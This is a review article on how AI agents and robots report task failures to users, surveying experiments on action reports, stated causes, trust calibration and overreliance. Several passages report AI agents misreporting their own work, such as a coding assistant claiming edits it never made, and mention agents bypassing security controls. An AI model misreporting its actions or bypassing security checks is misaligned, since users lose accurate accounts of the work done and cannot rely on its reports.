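# Explaining AI agent failures to users: effects on diagnosis and trust

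## What an agent can tell its user when a task fails

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by acting on software or the physical world. Unlike a chat assistant, which answers a question and leaves the rest to the user, an agent might book a train, edit files or carry a milk carton to the counter. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that perceives its environment, reasons with some degree of autonomy and acts towards goals that a user has set. The paper treats autonomy as a matter of degree, since deployments differ in how much the system does between points of human involvement.

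An agent's run leaves a trace, a record of its steps, the results its tools returned and the reasons it stated. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) call raw traces cumbersome to inspect. A user who does not open the trace depends on what the agent reports, which is often a notification, a short message for someone who is not watching the agent.

When a task fails, an agent's notification can list what the agent did, give the cause of the failure, or tell the user what to do next. The designer's choice among these may affect whether the user finds the fault, picks a remedy that works, and trusts the agent as much as its reliability warrants. No known experiment has varied only whether a current language-model agent's notification states the cause. The evidence comes from closely related tests with household and remote robots, a game-playing agent, coding agents,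 a web-browsing agent and chat assistants.

### One failed booking, four messages

Suppose someone asks an agent to book the 8:10 train to London for Friday 12 March and to pay with the card saved in their account. The agent finds the train, fills in the passenger's name, submits the payment form and gets an error, because the card expired at the end of February. It stops there. The notification could take any of these forms:

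| Kind of message | Wording |
|---|---|
| Bare status | Booking failed. |
| Action report | Selected the 8:10 on 12 March and entered the passenger details. The payment step failed. |
| Diagnosis | Payment failed because the saved card expired in February. |
| Action recommendation | Add a valid card to the account, then start the booking again. |

The user learns from the bare status that there is no ticket, which is useful to know before the day of travel. But they can then only retry, which will fail in the same way, or read the trace.

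An action report tells the user what the agent did or which step failed, but not why. If an agent booking a train ticket reports that the payment failed, the user can rule out a sold-out train or a problem with the passenger's name. But the user still doesn't know whether the card has expired, the bank has blocked it, the account is empty, a security code went to a phone nobody checked, or the payment company has an outage. The user therefore can't tell whether to wait an hour and try again, which would only help if the cause was an outage.

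Real action reports have the same gap. In *Explainable AI for System Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2020) wrote pairs of messages for a simulated household robot, one giving only the failed action and the other adding a "because" clause. The same short message, that the robot could not move its arm to the desired object, was used both when the object was too far away and when it was too close to other objects. Anyone who wants to help has to know whether to bring the object nearer or clear the space around it.

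A diagnosis states the cause of the failure, so the user can work out several remedies and choose among them, such as entering the new card's details, using a different card, or asking a colleague to pay. It also helps with later tasks, because the user can see that the hotel booking planned for the evening uses the same card and will fail too. But a diagnosis is much more likely to be wrong than a report that "the payment step failed", and a user who believes a wrong diagnosis will try to fix the wrong thing.

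An action recommendation lets the user act fastest because they don't need to understand the failure. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, cite earlier work by Knepper and colleagues in which a robot's requests to untrained people succeeded when they were specific and told people what to do. This only works if the machine knows the remedy. Das and colleagues did not assume that it does, so they told people the cause and let them work out the remedy. A recommendation without a cause also leaves the user stuck when they cannot follow it. For example, someone with a single bank account may read "add a valid card" and give up, even though they have the replacement card in a drawer.

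Actual notifications mix these kinds, and there is no sharp line between an action report and a diagnosis. "Card declined" is more specific than "payment failed" but less specific than "card expired", and there is always a further cause to ask about, such as the bank posting the replacement card to an old address. A diagnosis can sensibly stop once it separates failures that need different remedies. The 2021 robot paper roughly follows this rule. It divides a failure type such as "object detection" into causes such as "object not present" and "object occluded", each with a remedy that a person could carry out. It leaves out complex hardware faults, which a layperson might be unable to repair however good the explanation.

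### Failures that produce no failure message

In another version of the example, the card is valid, but the agent picks Saturday 13 March instead of Friday 12, pays, and sends the notification "Your train to London is booked." The user discovers the mistake at the ticket barrier. The agent sends none of the four messages in this case, and better wording would not help, because an agent can report a failure only if something has detected it.

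The robot experiments have failure detection built in. In Das and colleagues' 2021 set-up, every action has a status code of 0 while it is running, 1 when it is complete and −1 when it has gone wrong. A failure is defined as a −1, which halts the plan, and the explanation starts from there. If the train booking used the same scheme, the expired card would produce a −1 at the payment step, but the wrong date would go undetected because every step would still end in a 1.

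A silent failure is one that the agent does not detect or that it reports as a success. The term covers both oversights and agents' inaccurate accounts of their own work. For their study, Mittal and colleagues used a language model to compose a scenario from real users' reports about the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. In the scenario, a user asked Copilot to create one file and replace a repeated paragraph in three others. Copilot reported that it had made all the changes, but the new file was empty and the other three were unchanged.

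Wang and colleagues coded 695 documented incidents from two public repositories, and in 152 of them nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. This category includes more than silent failures by agents, since 114 of the 152 came from settings in which a person took part at every step. In one of these, a consultancy published a report with fabricated references. In one of the more autonomous cases, Lovable, an agent that builds web applications, wrote a login check with inverted logic, which blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications shipped with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. Wang and colleagues caution that their counts describe the public record of incidents and don't measure how common each kind is in use.

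When an agent fails silently, no diagnosis is possible, but a notification can still help the user catch the mistake by listing what the agent did. If the notification had read "Booked: 8:10 to London, Saturday 13 March", a user who looked at the date could have seen that it was wrong. This works only if the list is accurate and the user reads it.

### Measuring whether the user found the fault

Experiments on failure messages often measure failure identification, the share of failures whose cause a person names correctly, and solution identification, the share for which the person names a fix that works.

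Both names come from the 2021 paper by Das and colleagues. Participants first judged six failures with no explanation, then twelve more with their group's type of message. The score was the change in F1 between the two stages. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a person's answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases the person finds). Because the score measures improvement over each person's own starting point, it can't be compared directly with a percentage from another study. The 2020 paper by Das and colleagues used plain percentages, one for choosing a correct solution and another for naming the action at which the plan failed.

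Naming the failed action is a much easier test than naming the cause. An action report states which action failed, so a user who reads it can score 100% on that test and still have to guess the remedy. If the five causes of a failed payment were equally likely, a user with only the action report would name the right one 20% of the time. The same user could score 60% on remedies by always answering "try a card from another bank", because that works for an expired card, a blocked card and an empty account. An action recommendation could raise the remedy score to 100% without helping the user identify the cause. Scores for causes and remedies had less room to differ in the robot experiments, because each simulated failure had a single cause and a single remedy, but everyday software failures are probably closer to the payment example.

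### Trust, and why more of it is not always better

The idea that people can trust a system too much or too little comes from research on industrial automation. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour that usually accompanies trust, but an operator may trust an automated controller and still not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on.

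Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See draw this as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability. Overtrust lies above the line and leads people to use the system where it can't do the job. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a malfunctioning navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Distrust lies below the line and leads people to give up benefits they could have had, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers.

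Lee and See also use "resolution" for how much trust changes when a system's capability changes, and "functional specificity" for how well trust distinguishes one of the system's functions from another. Calibrated trust in an agent is therefore high where the agent is reliable and low where it is not. A user of the train agent, for example, might reasonably trust it to find departures but distrust it with dates.

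Whether a rise in trust is good or bad depends on what the user expected before. Suppose an agent completes 80% of its tasks, but a sceptical user expects 60% and an optimistic user expects 85%. If a well-worded explanation after a failure raises both expectations by ten percentage points, the sceptic's error shrinks from 20 points to 10, while the optimist's grows from 5 to 15. A study that measured only the change in trust would record the same gain for both users.

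Questionnaires make it even harder to judge whether trust is appropriate, because a trust score of 5 out of 7 does not correspond to any particular success rate. Researchers therefore tend to vary how trustworthy the system is and observe how much people rely on it, as *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes. The paper also points out that studies measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, even though they are separate concepts.

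Overreliance means accepting an agent's work when it is wrong. The opposite mistake is rejecting or redoing sound work. Both need to be counted. In a hypothetical case, an agent fails 20 of 100 tasks, and the user steps in on 12 of the failed tasks and 8 of the sound ones. The overreliance rate is 40% (8 of 20 failed tasks accepted), and the needless intervention rate is 10% (8 of 80 sound tasks). The table compares this user with three others who have the same agent.

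| User | Steps in on failed tasks (of 20) | Steps in on sound tasks (of 80) | Overreliance | Needless intervention | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user in the example | 12 | 8 | 40% | 10% | 84 |
| Steps in at random, on one task in five | 4 | 16 | 80% | 20% | 68 |
| Never steps in | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Steps in twice as often as in the example | 16 | 24 | 20% | 30% | 72 |

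The user in the example and the one who steps in at random both accept 80 tasks out of 100. This matches the agent's success rate, so both look perfectly calibrated if only total acceptance is measured. The user who steps in twice as often has halved their overreliance but makes more wrong decisions overall, 28 instead of 16. Whether that is worse depends on the stakes, since a ticket for the wrong day can ruin a trip, while a needless check may take a minute. A failure message that makes people warier of every task would produce this last pattern, and an experiment that reported only overreliance would make the message look successful.

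Some studies use neither rate. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), they measure only whether the person and the AI together do better than the person alone. A score based on outcomes can hide large differences in how often people catch failures. In the table, someone who catches 60% of the failures makes only four more right decisions than someone who never checks.

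Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and concluded that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately. A person can express high trust in a system just because it agrees with them. The review also shows why methods from older research are hard to apply to agents. In 20 of the 22 experiments, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's advice and could then revise it. This let researchers distinguish people who abandoned a correct answer for bad advice from those who were wrong from the start. Someone who asks an agent to make a booking has no first answer to compare, because they delegated the task to avoid doing it themselves. Researchers studying agents are therefore mostly limited to the simpler count in the table.

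### What users report going wrong

How much this matters in practice depends on which failures people run into. The broadest survey of the question is the October 2026 study by Mittal and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Microsoft. They studied delegation failures, cases in which an agent departs from what its user expected about how the work should go, whether or not the task succeeds. They excluded service outages and lack of ability, such as when an agent cannot solve a coding problem. Their definition would probably cover the wrong date reported as a success, but not the booking that stops at an expired card.

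The MANDATE taxonomy sorts agent failures into 23 categories in seven groups. It draws on 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A first list of categories came from reading 120 failure reports by hand, and a language model then searched larger samples for cases that did not fit. An automatic classifier found 4,367 posts that described at least one such failure, with 6,623 separate instances in total. On a sample of 95 posts labeled by people, the classifier was rarely wrong when it flagged a failure (average precision 0.95), but it missed about a third of the failures the annotators found.

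The largest category, at 15.4% of instances, is agents that keep running without making progress. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to add four languages to an app and came back 20 minutes later to find it still "thinking", with no files changed. The session ended when the user hit the daily usage limit. Agents breached explicit instructions in 13.0% of instances and departed from the expected or agreed course of work in 11.5%. In 10.3%, the agent's report did not match what it did, typically because it described actions it never took. An agent that is stuck in a loop or reports an edit it never made sends no failure message, and these two categories together make up about a quarter of all instances.

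Mittal and colleagues warn that these shares do not measure how common each kind of failure is, because people post about what is unusual or infuriating and Reddit users are not typical of everyone who uses agents. To check this, the researchers had 73 experienced agent users read short scenarios covering five of the categories in July and August 2026 and say whether the same thing had happened to them. The ranking of categories by how often participants had experienced them was essentially uncorrelated with the ranking on Reddit (a coefficient of 0.031, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Excessive flattery or apology, for example, had happened to 13 of the 16 people who rated it but makes up 1.3% of the Reddit instances. Unprompted recall was also a poor guide, since only about half of the participants described a specific failure of their own when asked for one at the start.

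Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it was to notice. Across the 23 categories, they tended to rate more severe kinds of failure as harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). They rated bypassing a security control as the most severe. Misreporting of actions was also among the failures they considered both serious and hard to notice. Needless requests for permission, which are easy to notice, ranked near the bottom for severity.

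Part of that correlation may arise because some participants rated failures they had only imagined. Of the 365 ratings, 187 came from people who had experienced the failure themselves. The rest were guesses, and people who were guessing tended to rate failures as more serious and harder to notice. For that reason alone, a category that few participants had experienced would tend to be rated as more severe and harder to notice. Ratings from experience are also limited, because people can't report failures they never noticed.

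When an agent gave a false report, participants tended to check its work by hand. One participant, whose agent had changed more than the task required, threw the changes away and redid the fix. That user now reads changes line by line before accepting any of them, instead of trusting the agent's summary.

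## Naming the failed step or naming its cause: robot and game experiments

Experiments with robots come closest to directly comparing an action report with a diagnosis. In the 2021 study by Das and colleagues, a simulated robot with wheels, one arm and a camera in its head had to move an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The researchers combined five objects, such as a milk carton and a cup, with six causes of failure to produce 30 failures. For example, the object could be missing, hidden from the camera, too far away or too close to other objects, or the robot's controller could fail while it drove.

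Each participant belonged to one of five groups, which differed only in the message that came with a failure:

| Group | What the message contains | Message when the object is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | (no message) |
| Action-based | The failed action | "Robot could not find the object." |
| Context-based | The failed action and its cause | The action-based message, plus "because the object is hidden from view" |
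| Action-based with history | The last completed action and the failed action | The robot had "finished scanning objects at its current location" and then failed to find the one it wanted |
| Context-based with history | The last completed action, the failed action and its cause | As above, ending "because the desired object is hidden from view" |

An action-based message identifies the step that failed, and a context-based message also gives the cause. The versions with history also show how far the robot got, but that alone doesn't explain what stopped it.

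Das and colleagues recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded ten who made no mistakes in the first stage, assuming they were not novices, which left 13 to 15 people per group. Everyone first watched three videos of the robot succeeding. The first six failures, which participants judged without help, covered each cause once, and the next twelve covered each cause twice. Each failure was shown as a short animation with three still views of the final scene. In the second stage, participants saw their score after each answer, so even the group without messages could learn from its mistakes. A message therefore had to help more than practice with feedback did to show a benefit.

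### What the stated cause added

People who read the cause improved more at identifying failures than people who read only about actions (t(67) = 2.923, p = 0.014). If the two kinds of message were equally useful, a gap at least this large would appear in about 14 of every 1,000 such experiments. This comparison pools the versions with and without history. The table gives the main comparisons for both measures.

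| Comparison | Failure identification | Solution identification |
|---|---|---|
| Context-based against no message | Better (p = 0.0012) | Better (p = 0.007) |
| Context-based against action-based | Better (p = 0.014) | No significant difference reported |
| With history against no message | Better (p = 0.003) | Better (p = 0.006) |

The result for remedies is weaker than the result for causes. Each cause had only one remedy, so people who were better at naming the cause should also have been better at choosing the remedy. They did choose better than the group without messages, but not significantly better than the group that had read action reports. The groups may have been too small to show the difference.

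In their 2020 study, the same three researchers found that context-based messages helped people choose a remedy, while action-based messages brought no significant improvement. This is consistent with the idea that users need to know the cause in order to act, but it doesn't establish that context-based messages are better, because the difference between the two messages may not itself be significant. The 2021 study compared them directly and showed that context-based messages were better for finding the cause, but it didn't settle whether they were better for finding the remedy.

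Das and colleagues also separated causes that people could see in the scene, such as an object out of reach, from causes inside the robot, such as a software fault. They concluded that the fullest message, context-based with history, was especially valuable for internal causes. Compared with no message, it improved failure identification for both internal causes (p = 0.0018) and visible ones (p = 0.027), but it improved remedies only for internal causes (p = 0.044).

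The comparison with the plain action report points the other way, though. The fullest message had a significant advantage over it for visible causes (p = 0.017), but the researchers report no such advantage for internal ones. The "visible" causes may have been hard to see. A person standing in the kitchen can probably tell that a carton is too far from the robot's arm, but this is harder to judge from three pictures of a simulation. Each group had only about 14 people, so neither pattern is strong evidence.

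The researchers wrote the messages in these tests by hand. A deployed robot would have to produce its own, so Das and colleagues trained a small neural network to generate them from data such as the robot's speed, its distance from objects and the status code of each action. The network learned from 60 kitchen simulations and generated its messages word by word. Ten trained versions produced exactly the right message for an average of 81.81% of failures in an office that was not part of the training. The network was worst at distinguishing "too far away" from "too close to others", two causes that have the same action report.

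The best version then generated the messages for a second experiment, with 41 participants. People who read its messages improved much more at naming causes than people who read none (p = 0.00049), and its messages did not differ significantly from the handwritten ones. People who read its messages also did better at choosing remedies than those who read none, but that difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.060). The researchers had picked this version for its performance on the same office failures that the participants saw, so it would probably make more mistakes in another building.

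### Longer reports and vaguer causes

A designer who doesn't know the cause of a failure might instead give users a longer account of what the agent did. The 2021 study doesn't establish whether this history helps on its own. People who read messages with history did better than people who read nothing, but half of the groups with history were also told the cause, so the benefit may have come from that.

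Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, adapted the same four kinds of message to a simulated remote inspection robot. Their 238 participants watched videos of missions at a gas station, five of which failed. After each video, participants chose what had happened from a list and rated their confidence, then read the robot's message and answered again. The difference between the two answers measures what the message added to the video. A control group read a message that only restated the robot's goal.

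Both kinds of message that included the cause made people's answers more accurate than the control message or either action-based message did. The context-based version explained that the robot was "low on power", so an operator would know to recharge it. The action-based messages, with or without history, slightly reduced accuracy, though not significantly. In the version with history, the robot described how it left its starting point, followed its path, slowed to a stop and could not continue. People who read this became more confident in their answers without becoming more accurate. Robb and colleagues warn that such misplaced confidence could have serious consequences in real operations. They also note that their participants were lay people and expert operators might prefer shorter messages.

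A message can contain the word "because" without giving a useful cause. In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) filmed a real robot that had to pick up a screw and put it in a caddy, a small tray for gearbox parts. In one video the screw bin was empty, in another an experimenter moved the bin while the robot was reaching for a screw, and in a third the caddy was too far away. Each of the 186 participants watched all three failures, with a different type of message for each one.

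The simplest message stated only that the robot could not complete its task. Another used a template in which the robot could not do one thing because it "was not able to" do another, such as pick a screw because it could not detect one. This message names a larger step and the smaller step within it that failed, but not why the smaller step failed. The most informative message named an assumption that no longer held. To produce it, the researchers added checks to the robot's program to monitor conditions the task depended on.

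| What went wrong | Correct cause after bare status | Correct cause after failed action | Correct cause after violated assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screw bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Screw bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

When the bin was empty, 52% of the people who read about the failed action wrongly answered that the bin contained screws the robot could not detect, compared with 5% of those who read the bare status. The message was true, because the robot had failed to detect a screw, but it led people to suspect a fault in the robot's vision when the bin only needed more screws. Among those who read about the violated assumption, 27% still chose the same wrong answer. An action report can therefore mislead people as well as help them too little, because they infer the missing cause from the failed step.

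Confidence again rose faster than accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated their confidence in the cause they chose at 5.21 after a bare status message, 5.72 after a message naming the failed action and 6.00 after one naming the violated assumption. In the moved-bin case, people were no more accurate after the failed-action message than after the bare status.

The messages differed in timing as well as wording, so some of the advantage in the table could be due to timing. The robot checked its assumptions before attempting an action, so messages about violated assumptions came earlier. A message that arrives just after someone has moved the bin may help viewers connect the two events. Participants also rated the timing of these messages as more appropriate.

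A message that states a cause must also be specific enough to act on. Das and Chernova (2021), in *Semantic-Based Explainable AI*, found that the context-based messages from the earlier kitchen study could be too vague. If a credit card lay under a newspaper, the old system could report only that the card was "occluded". Their new system identified objects in the camera image and the relations between them, so it could report that the card was underneath a newspaper. It could also use an object's attributes, such as a vase's fragility, which the old system could not express.

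The 90 participants judged 16 failures without help and another 16 with their group's type of message. Some of the new messages listed every relation the system had found for the object, while others included only the relation or relations that an algorithm ranked as most relevant to the failure. Across all failures, the ranked messages improved failure identification more than no message, the older context-based messages or the unranked lists (p < 0.001 for each comparison). The unranked lists included the true cause but obscured it with facts such as what else was near the object.

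The older messages hurt people's understanding when an attribute of the object caused the failure. The system that generated them could name only a few spatial causes, so it could never give the right one. An agent has the same problem whenever the cause of a failure is missing from its list of possible causes. If it has to pick from the list anyway, its diagnosis will be wrong, and reporting only the failed action would be safer.

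The ranked messages were less effective when a failure had two causes, for example when an object was both underneath one thing and too close to another. In these cases, messages significantly improved failure identification only when they were based on a correct, hand-labeled description of the scene, not on the system's own reading of it. The system classified relations between objects correctly 84.9% of the time, which was good enough for single causes but apparently not for combinations.

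### When people can already see the problem

The people in these experiments watched recordings or looked at pictures. In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) instead had 55 people, none of whom had physically worked with a robot before, work beside a real one. They could see the failures directly and had to fix them by hand. The person took household items out of a basket and laid them on a table, and the robot tried to put them on a shelf. Over four rounds of four items, nine of the 16 items led to a planned failure, in which the robot could not pick the item up, carry it or reach its place on the shelf.

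The robot always shook its head and made a gesture that fitted the failure, then spoke at one of three levels of detail. At the low level, it named the failed action ("I can't carry the object"). At the medium level, it added the cause ("because it is too heavy for my arm"). At the high level, it also mentioned the step it had just completed. These levels follow the action-based and context-based messages of Das and colleagues, but here the robot also asked for a specific kind of help at every level. Even the shortest message for a heavy item ended with "Carry it for me".

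When the robot could not pick something up, naming the cause made no difference. In the first round, everyone at the low and high levels resolved this failure. A person who sees a gripper close around nothing and hears "Hand it to me" can help without knowing that the item was too wide.

The robot's failures to place an item were much harder to resolve. The item belonged on a lower shelf that the arm could not reach, but many people probably thought any shelf would do and put it on the upper one. In the first round, 2 of the 11 people who heard the low-level message put the item in the right place, compared with 20 of the 33 who heard the high-level message (p = 0.0339). In the third and fourth rounds, people who had heard low-level messages throughout still succeeded only 18% of the time, while those who had heard high-level messages throughout succeeded 73% of the time.

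The stated cause may not fully explain this, because the robot's request also changed between levels. At the low level it said, "Place it for me". At the high level it asked the person to put the item "on the shelf location that is out of my reach", which practically tells them where it goes. The medium level helps to separate the two effects, because it gave the cause but asked only for the object to be placed. Of the 11 people who had always heard this version, five (45%) succeeded in the third round and four (36%) in the fourth, about halfway between the other two groups. That would suggest that the cause and the more precise request both helped, but the group was small and Khanna and colleagues did not design the experiment to test this.

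The results for failures to carry an item went against the researchers' expectations. In the first round, 9 of 11 people succeeded after the low-level message, 6 of 11 after the medium-level one, and 32 of 33 after the high-level one. People at the medium level also took longer. Khanna and colleagues suggest that extra information can get in the way, since people tend to prefer simpler explanations. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why the high-level message, which was even longer, worked best. Everyone in the medium group succeeded by the third round, so the poor start could be due to chance in a small group or to a difficulty that disappears with practice.

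The researchers also tested whether the robot could explain a failure fully once and then keep its messages short. They studied repeated failures because people who don't know what a robot can do may cause the same failure again, according to an earlier description of the experiment, *User Study Exploring the Role of Explanation of Failures by Robots* (2023). One group heard the high-level message in the first round and low-level messages after that. In the last two rounds, this group's success rate with the hard-to-reach shelf was between 36% and 64%, while people who had heard only low-level messages stayed at 18%. The difference in success was not significant in the third round, but the group that had heard the high-level message was significantly faster. This gives some support to the idea that a diagnosis can help people in later tasks because they remember the cause.

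People seem to want to know the cause of a failure even when knowing it doesn't help them act. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched a robot fail to hand over a cup that was slightly out of its reach. The researchers varied how much the robot's movements revealed about the cause and whether it shook its head. In all six versions, participants thought the robot should explain itself and wanted to know why it had failed.

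*RFM-HRI* (2026), a study of robots that fetch medical items, found that 63.9% of users preferred the robot to be open about a failure in words, and this preference did not differ significantly between types of failure. Khanna and colleagues, by contrast, found that a message helped much more with some failures than with others, yet people in their first round were about equally satisfied with all three levels of detail. A designer who asked those users which message they liked would have learned little about which one helped get the item onto the right shelf.

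### Showing what the agent expected to see

Robots like the one in the simulated kitchen follow a planned series of steps, so a system can at least identify the step that failed. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has no such list. It learns a policy through trial and error, and the policy maps each observation to the action expected to earn the most reward. If the agent walks past the stove, the policy doesn't contain a stated reason.

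Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, explain such failures by showing the user what the world would have looked like if the agent had done the right thing. Their agent has learned a world model, which predicts how its actions will change its surroundings. The model estimates Pr(next state | current state, action), the probability of each possible next state given the current state and an action. They add a reverse world model, which estimates Pr(current state | next state, action). It learns from the same recorded experience as the ordinary model, but in reverse order and without the rewards.

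Suppose the agent should have picked up an ingredient but walked on. The ordinary world model first predicts what would have happened if the agent had picked it up. The reverse model uses that predicted outcome and the desired action to infer what the world should have looked like just before, and a decoder turns this state into an image. Because both models were trained on a world in which nothing had been moved, the image shows the ingredient in its usual place. The user can compare this image with what the agent saw and notice that the ingredient is missing.

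To test this, the researchers built a small game world in which an agent makes coffee from ingredients such as lava and milk straight from a cow. The odd recipes stopped people from relying on what they knew about real coffee. The researchers trained the agents in a world that never changed, deliberately making them so dependent on it that a small change would cause them to fail. They then removed, moved or blocked an object and recorded what happened.

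All 70 participants watched videos of four failures, along with four snapshots from each run. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with a generated image of what the agent had expected. Participants picked the object responsible from four options and what had happened to it from another four, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of getting both right.

Singh and colleagues had four hypotheses, and the results supported all of them. The first was that the images would help people recognize the cause. Participants with the images were right 64.86% of the time, and those without them 26.52%. The gap was significant for each kind of change:

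| Change to the game world | Correct with expected image | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Object not needed for the recipe removed | 27% | 3% |
| Needed object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Needed object blocked | 62% | 27% |
| Needed object removed | 84% | 42% |

The images helped least when the missing object had nothing to do with the recipe. Only 10 of the 37 people who saw them found the cause, compared with 1 of the 33 who did not. Perhaps people did not suspect an object that the agent had no apparent reason to need. An explanation would be most valuable for this kind of failure, since common sense is of little use in finding the cause.

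The results supported the second, third and fourth hypotheses. People with the images were more satisfied with the information they received (p ≈ 0.0036), trusted the agent more (p ≈ 0.034) and found the task less mentally demanding, reporting a significantly lower workload on a standard questionnaire (p ≈ 0.0001). They took about as long per failure as the other group (3.55 minutes against 3.68). The extra images apparently saved effort elsewhere, perhaps because people had less need to search the video.

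Higher trust is harder to interpret than the other three results. Both groups watched the same agents fail at all four tasks, so the group that saw the images had no evidence that the agents were more reliable. Robb and colleagues and LeMasurier and colleagues also found the highest trust ratings after messages that included the cause. None of these ratings show whether people would know when to rely on the agent, which is a different question from whether an explanation restores trust after a failure.

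The game experiment is also less like a choice between notifications than the kitchen experiments are. Singh and colleagues compared their images with no explanation, so we can't tell from the result how an action report would have done. The images also don't state a cause, though people can find one if they look closely enough to spot the difference. A phone notification would need to describe that difference in words.

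### True causes and known failures

In most of these comparisons, the stated cause was correct because the researchers had created the failure themselves, for example by hiding the milk. The experiments therefore measure the value of a correct diagnosis, and people who receive a wrong one may well do worse than people who receive none. The exceptions are the tests of automatically written messages, but Das and colleagues did not report separately how people did when the network's message was wrong.

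The participants also had more information than the reader of a notification usually would. They had seen the robot or the game, if only in pictures, and in several of the studies they chose the cause from a short list that included the right answer. Someone who learns from their phone that an agent failed has seen none of the run and has to think of possible causes unaided. A stated cause might help them more than it helped the participants, but they would also find it harder to notice if the cause was wrong, because they would have no observations to compare it with.

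Participants in all of these studies also knew that a failure had occurred. Khanna and colleagues did not warn participants that the robot might fail, but it shook its head and asked for help whenever it did. Even the least informative robot in the study by LeMasurier and colleagues announced that it could not complete its task. In the game experiment, the agents did not report their failures, so Singh and colleagues identified the moment when each agent left the best path and took one of the four snapshots at that point.

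## Remote robot operators who receive wrong diagnoses

A robot that diagnoses its own failures will sometimes name the wrong cause. *A Tale of Two Suggestions*, by Banerjee, Gombolay and Chernova, reports a 2020 experiment that used some deliberately wrong advice to test how people cope with it. The paper concerns robots that make hospital deliveries or take inventory in shops with no expert nearby. When such a robot fails, it might contact a call centre, where an operator has to work out what is wrong and how to fix it. Software could help the operator with a diagnosis, an action recommendation or both.

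The 200 participants came from Mechanical Turk, and most had little experience with robots. They had to get a robot to a couch with a cup in its gripper. The robot was in a mock apartment with a couch, a dining table and a kitchen counter, and it could also handle a bowl and a jug. Participants thought they were guiding it live, but the web page played one of 285 recorded videos of a real robot after each command. At every step they could mark what they thought was wrong from a list of 11 diagnoses, and they chose the next action from a list of 17, up to a limit of 20 actions. This is closer to ordinary troubleshooting than a single question about a picture, because people could try something, watch the result and change their minds.

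Each participant faced one of four situations:

| What was wrong | Fewest actions needed |
|---|---|
| The objects were on the dining table, not on the counter where the robot's instructions placed them | 3 |
| The robot was wrong about its own location, so commands sent it to the wrong place | 4 |
| The jug hid the cup from view | 4 |
| The objects were in the wrong place, the jug hid the cup and the bowl sat on top of it | 7 |

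At every step, people who received advice saw three diagnoses, three recommended actions, or three of each. Stars next to each suggestion showed how certain the system was. When the advice was sound, the best next action had the most stars, and the diagnoses included a true one. On certain steps, the researchers replaced all three suggestions with wrong ones. Wrong diagnoses did not apply to the robot's situation, and wrong recommendations were actions the robot could take but not the best next step.

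Ten groups of 20 people took part. One group received no advice, and the other nine covered each combination of three kinds of advice and three levels of accuracy. At the highest level, the advice was always correct. In the groups labeled "90% accurate", it was wrong on the 2nd and 12th actions, and in those labeled "80% accurate", it was wrong on the 2nd, 5th, 12th and 15th.

These labels are misleading for short runs. Someone who finished in four actions got bad advice on one of them (25%), whether their group was labeled 80% or 90%.

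### What each kind of advice changed

The table compares each kind of advice with no advice, across all levels of accuracy. Each percentage is the probability, under the researchers' statistical model, that the advice had a positive effect of any size.

| Advice | Resolved the failure | Chose the best next action | Chose a correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses only | No clear effect reported | No clear effect reported | Small gain (97.8%) |
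| Recommended actions only | Large gain (97.2%) | Medium gain (97.0%) | No clear effect reported |
| Both | Large gain (96.2%) | Medium gain (99.0%) | Medium gain (98.7%) |

Each kind of advice mainly improved answers to the question it addressed, but the effect sizes are very uncertain. In the model, recommended actions multiplied the odds of resolving the failure by about 6.6, with an 89% interval of 1.3 to 29.

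Correct diagnoses gave people surprisingly little help in choosing what to do next. Among participants who always received sound diagnoses, the median participant chose a correct diagnosis 86% of the time but the best next action only 50% of the time. Among those who always received sound recommendations, the median participant chose the best action 76% of the time, and all 20 people resolved the failure.

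This is probably because these repairs took several steps. An operator who knows that the jug is hiding the cup still has to work out that the robot must pick up the jug and put it down before reaching for the cup. In the kitchen experiments by Das and colleagues, which tested context-based messages, each cause had a single remedy, so people who knew the cause had little left to work out.

Banerjee and colleagues did not measure time. The closest substitute is the share of best actions, since every detour takes a real robot extra time. But an operator who reads six suggestions before each command might take fewer steps and still finish later.

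### What happened when the advice was wrong

People diagnosed failures less accurately when the suggested diagnoses were less accurate. Among those who received only diagnoses, the median share of correct choices was 86% when the suggestions were always correct and 59% in the "80% accurate" group. The latter group also followed the suggestions less often, 66% of the time instead of 88%. These averages don't show whether people recognized and rejected the bad suggestions, which would be ideal, or whether a few errors made them less willing to follow the good ones too.

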